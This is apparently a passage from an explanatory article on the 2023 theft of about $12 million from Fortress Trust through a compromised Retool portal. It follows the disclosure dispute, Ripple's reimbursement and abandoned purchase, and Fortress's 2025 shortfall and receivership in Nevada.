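A handful of Fortress's clients reached their funds through a web portal made with Retool. CoinDesk's sources said Retool had built the portal, which would be unusual because Retool's customers normally build their own apps. CNCF TAG Security's *Spear Phishing Attack Targets Customers of Retool Development Platform*, part of a catalogue of software supply-chain attacks, refers to a portal "built using Retool", which fits Retool's business better. Who built the portal matters for blame because the builder decided what a logged-in user could do without further checks.

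To move bitcoin, someone has to sign a transaction with the private key that controls the coins, and nobody can reverse the transfer once the network has confirmed it. Fortress used wallets from two specialist companies, Fireblocks and BitGo. All three companies said the attackers had not breached either wallet provider. The attackers didn't need to, because the portal could send requests to Fortress's platform, which could already request transfers.

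According to Fireblocks' *In Response to the Fortress Trust Hack*, the attacker used the compromised tool to act on Fortress's platform on behalf of its users. The outside service had a "preconfigured automated authorization", and Fireblocks blocked the transfers once they reached a preset limit.

The theft therefore probably went roughly as follows. The attackers reset a user's Retool password, opened the portal as that user and entered a withdrawal to their own address. The portal passed the request to Fortress's platform, which sent it on to Fireblocks. Fireblocks' software checked the request against Fortress's rules, which didn't require a person to approve it, and let it through. The attackers could then repeat this until they hit the limit.

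CNCF TAG Security suggests that the attackers may also have changed source code. They might have been able to if one of the stolen accounts belonged to someone who builds apps, but neither Retool nor Fireblocks mentioned such a change, and the theft didn't require one.

Fireblocks said the limit had "drastically" reduced the damage. That may be true, but at least $12 million had already gone, and Fireblocks didn't disclose how high the limit was or whether it applied per customer or per day. It stressed that its software had followed the rules "as intended by Fortress".

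Most of the stolen crypto was Bitcoin, along with small amounts of USDC and USDT, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each. No BS Bitcoin's *Fortress Lost Customer Funds Prior to Acquisition by Ripple* repeated a rumour that about 450 bitcoin were stolen. At the time's price of roughly $26,000 a coin, that would have been about $11.7 million, which is compatible with Purcell's figure.

### The coins that did not move

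Swan Bitcoin, a brokerage, also used Fortress as a custodian, but said its clients' coins had not moved. BitGo held them in cold storage, with the keys kept offline. According to DailyCoin's *Swan Bitcoin Defensive Following Fortress Hack*, BitGo had to approve every transfer, and Swan, Fortress and BitGo compared their records daily. Swan said video calls and physical access also protected the coins. Under these arrangements, an intruder in Fortress's systems would still have needed BitGo's approval to transfer them.

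This attack probably didn't test any of those checks. BitGo's chief executive, Mike Belshe, wrote that the compromised integration had not put any of Fortress's assets at BitGo at risk, which suggests that the portal couldn't reach those wallets. If so, Swan's experience supports keeping a vendor's tool away from most of the money more than it supports video calls.

A custodian can't run everything that way, because some clients need to move money within minutes. For them it keeps a "hot" wallet, whose keys are online. Belshe said the thieves had taken the funds from Fortress's hot wallets at Fireblocks. The important decision was how much those wallets could release without human review.

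After examining its forensic evidence, Retool also wrote that customers who had "built secure apps" repelled the attack even though they had lost control of their accounts. Retool didn't say how many customers this was or what their apps did differently, and the remark conveniently turned attention from its own failure to its customers' designs. But the claim is plausible, because an app can, for example, block payments to a new address for a day or require a second person to confirm a withdrawal through a separate system. Retool recommended extra protection for apps that can do something dangerous and irreversible, which would include sending bitcoin.

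### Whose fault it was

Purcell repeatedly blamed the vendor, not Fortress or its wallet providers. He had a good argument, since Fortress had no control over who at Retool could reset its users' passwords.

Roberts (2023) pointed out in *Ripple’s deal for Fortress included a bailout for customers* that criminals often attack a company through a supplier with weaker security. He argued that any firm serious about security guards against this, especially one whose business is protecting other people's assets.

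On the evidence available, Retool was to blame for the break-in that let the attackers pose as Fortress's users, and Fortress was to blame for much of the size of the loss, because its settings let them steal more than $12 million. Fortress had also put the portal on Retool's cloud, although most of Retool's crypto customers ran the software themselves. Fortress had the stronger duty to the four customers, because they had entrusted their assets to it, not Retool.

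### What Fortress disclosed, and when

Fortress told Fireblocks about the theft on Monday 28 August, the day after the attack and a day before Retool notified its customers. So Fortress seems to have discovered the theft before hearing from Retool. A robbed customer may have alerted Retool to the attack.

Nevada's regulator heard about the incident on 1 September. Fortress first told the public on 7 September, when it wrote on X that the compromise of a vendor's cloud tools had affected four customers. It said that it had fully restored their accounts, that its own systems were secure and that there was "no loss of funds". It had also cut off the vendor, which it didn't name.

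The next day Ripple, a crypto payments company that already owned a small stake in Fortress, announced a deal to buy it. Neither company mentioned that Ripple had agreed to help repay the robbed customers. The Block's *Ripple made Fortress customers hit by security incident whole* revealed this on 11 September. Ripple then said the incident had sped up talks already under way. It blamed a "third-party analytics vendor", although the tool involved could move customers' money.

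Purcell gave the size of the loss on 12 September. CoinDesk named Retool as the vendor on 13 September. Retool published its own account the same day but did not name Fortress.

Fortress's claim of "no loss of funds" was defensible only if it referred to customers' balances. Ripple later said that all the customers had their money back within a week, so the balances may well have been correct when Fortress posted. But readers had no way to know that thieves had taken millions of dollars, or that Fortress had needed help to replace the money.

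Belshe attacked Fortress for this on 11 September, writing that its clients "deserved enough respect to get the whole truth". He said BitGo had urged Fortress to disclose the theft immediately. CoinGeek, an outlet hostile to much of the crypto industry, printed his criticism at length along with Purcell's reply. Purcell accused Belshe of "flat-out lies" and of breaking a confidentiality agreement. He said Belshe had known about the theft from the first day, had helped plan the announcement, and was bitter because BitGo had wanted to buy Fortress but lost out to Ripple.

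Purcell confirmed a multimillion-dollar loss five days after Fortress's post, which supports Belshe's main complaint. Belshe also had reasons to criticise Fortress besides a belief in openness, including the wish to keep BitGo's name clear of the theft. Purcell's claim about the planning, even if true, doesn't contradict Belshe's, since Belshe could have joined the discussions and argued for disclosure there.

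### Who repaid the customers

Purcell told Weiss that "we covered it right away". Ripple first told The Block that it had stepped in to reimburse customers, and later told CoinDesk that Fortress had covered most of the affected customers and Ripple the rest. Only four customers were affected, so "most" presumably means three, and the fourth could still have accounted for most of the money.

A person with direct knowledge of the deal told CoinDesk that Ripple had made a $15 million down payment on the purchase to help Fortress repay customers. If Fortress used this advance to repay them, both its claim to have covered customers and Ripple's claim to have supplied the money could be true. The payment equalled the top of Purcell's range for the theft, so Fortress may have contributed little of its own money.

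Ripple then abandoned the purchase. Protos' *Scott Purcell-linked Fortress Trust fails like Prime Trust before it* dates the announcement to 28 September. Ripple's chief executive, Brad Garlinghouse, praised the Fortress team and said Ripple would remain an investor, but the statement quoted by Finextra gave no reason. (Finextra also reported that news of the theft had broken only a day earlier, when in fact Purcell had confirmed it 16 days before.)

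The deal had always depended on due diligence and regulators' approval. Nevada began a full examination of Fortress on 25 September, three days before Ripple's announcement, though nobody has publicly connected the two events. It is also unclear what happened to the $15 million. If Fortress had to return it, the theft cost the company far more than Purcell's assurances suggested.

### Lawsuits and the missing bitcoin

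Fortress had promised to hold the vendor accountable, but no lawsuit by Fortress against Retool has come to light. The two may have settled privately, or their contract may have limited what Retool owed. The Cloud Security Alliance noted no reported compliance violations related to the breach.

Purcell said the FBI and the Secret Service were involved, but no public case appears to concern these coins. In an article about charges against alleged members of Scattered Spider, CPO Magazine stated outright that the group had robbed Fortress. But according to the article, the charges cover attacks from September 2021 to April 2023, ending four months before the theft, so they don't support the claim.

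Two years later Fortress was still trying to get its bitcoin back. Anthony Botticella, its chief executive from December 2023, said in a declaration attached to the regulator's 2025 petition that his priorities included work to "initiate recovery of the stolen Bitcoin", but he didn't report any success.

Recovering the stolen bitcoin could have more than covered Fortress's later shortfall. If bitcoin made up only half of a $12 million theft, the thieves took about 230 coins. Bitcoin traded above $100,000 in October 2025, so those coins would have been worth at least $23 million. Fortress's shortfall by then was about half that.

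### Fortress runs out of money

On 22 October 2025 Nevada ordered Fortress to stop accepting cash and crypto for custody. The Nevada Financial Institutions Division's *Order to Cease and Desist from Violations of NRS 669* put its position at approximately:

| | Owed to customers | Held | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $8,370,629 | $194,421 | $8,176,208 |
| Crypto | $3,923,000 | $1,097,000 | $2,826,000 |
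| Total | $12,293,629 | $1,291,421 | $11,002,208 |

Fortress held about two cents for every dollar of cash it owed. The amount owed was a tiny fraction of the billions Purcell had described in 2023. Customers may have withdrawn most of their assets in the meantime, but the regulator's figures don't show when or why the total fell.

The evidence that the theft caused the shortfall is weak, although the two are similar in size. Almost three-quarters of the shortfall was in cash, whereas the thieves took mostly bitcoin, and Fortress's customers had got their money back in 2023. Neither the order nor the main text of the petition mentions the theft. Both focus on Fortress's failure to reconcile its accounts, which means checking that what it recorded as belonging to customers matched what it held. The examination that uncovered this problem originally looked at Fortress's position on 30 June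 2023, two months before the attack.

The theft may still have weakened the company, particularly if it had to pay Ripple back. Botticella blamed "events that occurred prior" to his appointment, which could include the theft, but the only specific problems he named were unreconciled accounts and other compliance issues.

The regulator had known about those problems for some time. After its examination, it stopped Fortress from taking on new clients and demanded monthly reports. From November 2024, Fortress reported that it had reconciled nearly all its accounts and had enough capital, and in March 2025 the regulator let it take on new clients again. In October, Fortress announced that it was insolvent or nearly so, and then told the regulator it believed the reports had contained false or misleading information. The last possible buyer or lender pulled out around 20 October.

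DL News quoted the newsletter writer Austin Campbell asking, "Where was the regulator?" According to the petition, the regulator had been supervising Fortress closely for two years but had eased its restrictions, relying on figures that Fortress supplied.

Purcell denied to Protos that he had ever been a co-founder, employee, executive or board member of Fortress. His denial is hard to reconcile with 2023 press coverage, or with his complaint to Weiss that Belshe was whining about "me not selling the trust company to him". He had earlier founded Prime Trust, another Nevada custodian, which collapsed in 2023 owing customers more than $85 million in cash while holding less than $3 million. He blamed others for that failure and said he had stepped down as its chief executive in 2020.

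Fortress agreed to a receivership, in which a court puts an outsider in charge of a company's assets. The Clark County District Court's *Order Granting Petition for Appointment of Receiver and Other Permanent Relief* (2025) appointed John Guedry as receiver on 7 November. He may pursue Fortress's insurers, its former managers and anyone else it has a claim against, but he needs the court's permission to sue. In principle, he could pursue Retool if Fortress still has a claim and the time limit hasn't passed. Customers and other creditors also generally need the court's permission to sue Fortress.

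The Nevada Financial Institutions Division (2025) announced the receivership on 24 November and told customers to send questions to Guedry. On the same day, Georgia revoked Fortress's licence to transmit money, one of its 15 such state licences. The Georgia Department of Banking and Finance's *Final Order of Revocation of Money Transmitter License Issued to Fortress Trust* (2025) directed residents with unpaid claims to the insurer behind Fortress's surety bond, which is meant to cover debts a licensed company fails to pay.

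Guedry had until 22 December 2025, 45 days after the court's order, to file an inventory of what Fortress owned, and was to file regular accounts after that. Those filings may be in the court's records, but none seems to have drawn public attention in 2026, and it is still unclear how much Fortress's customers will get back.
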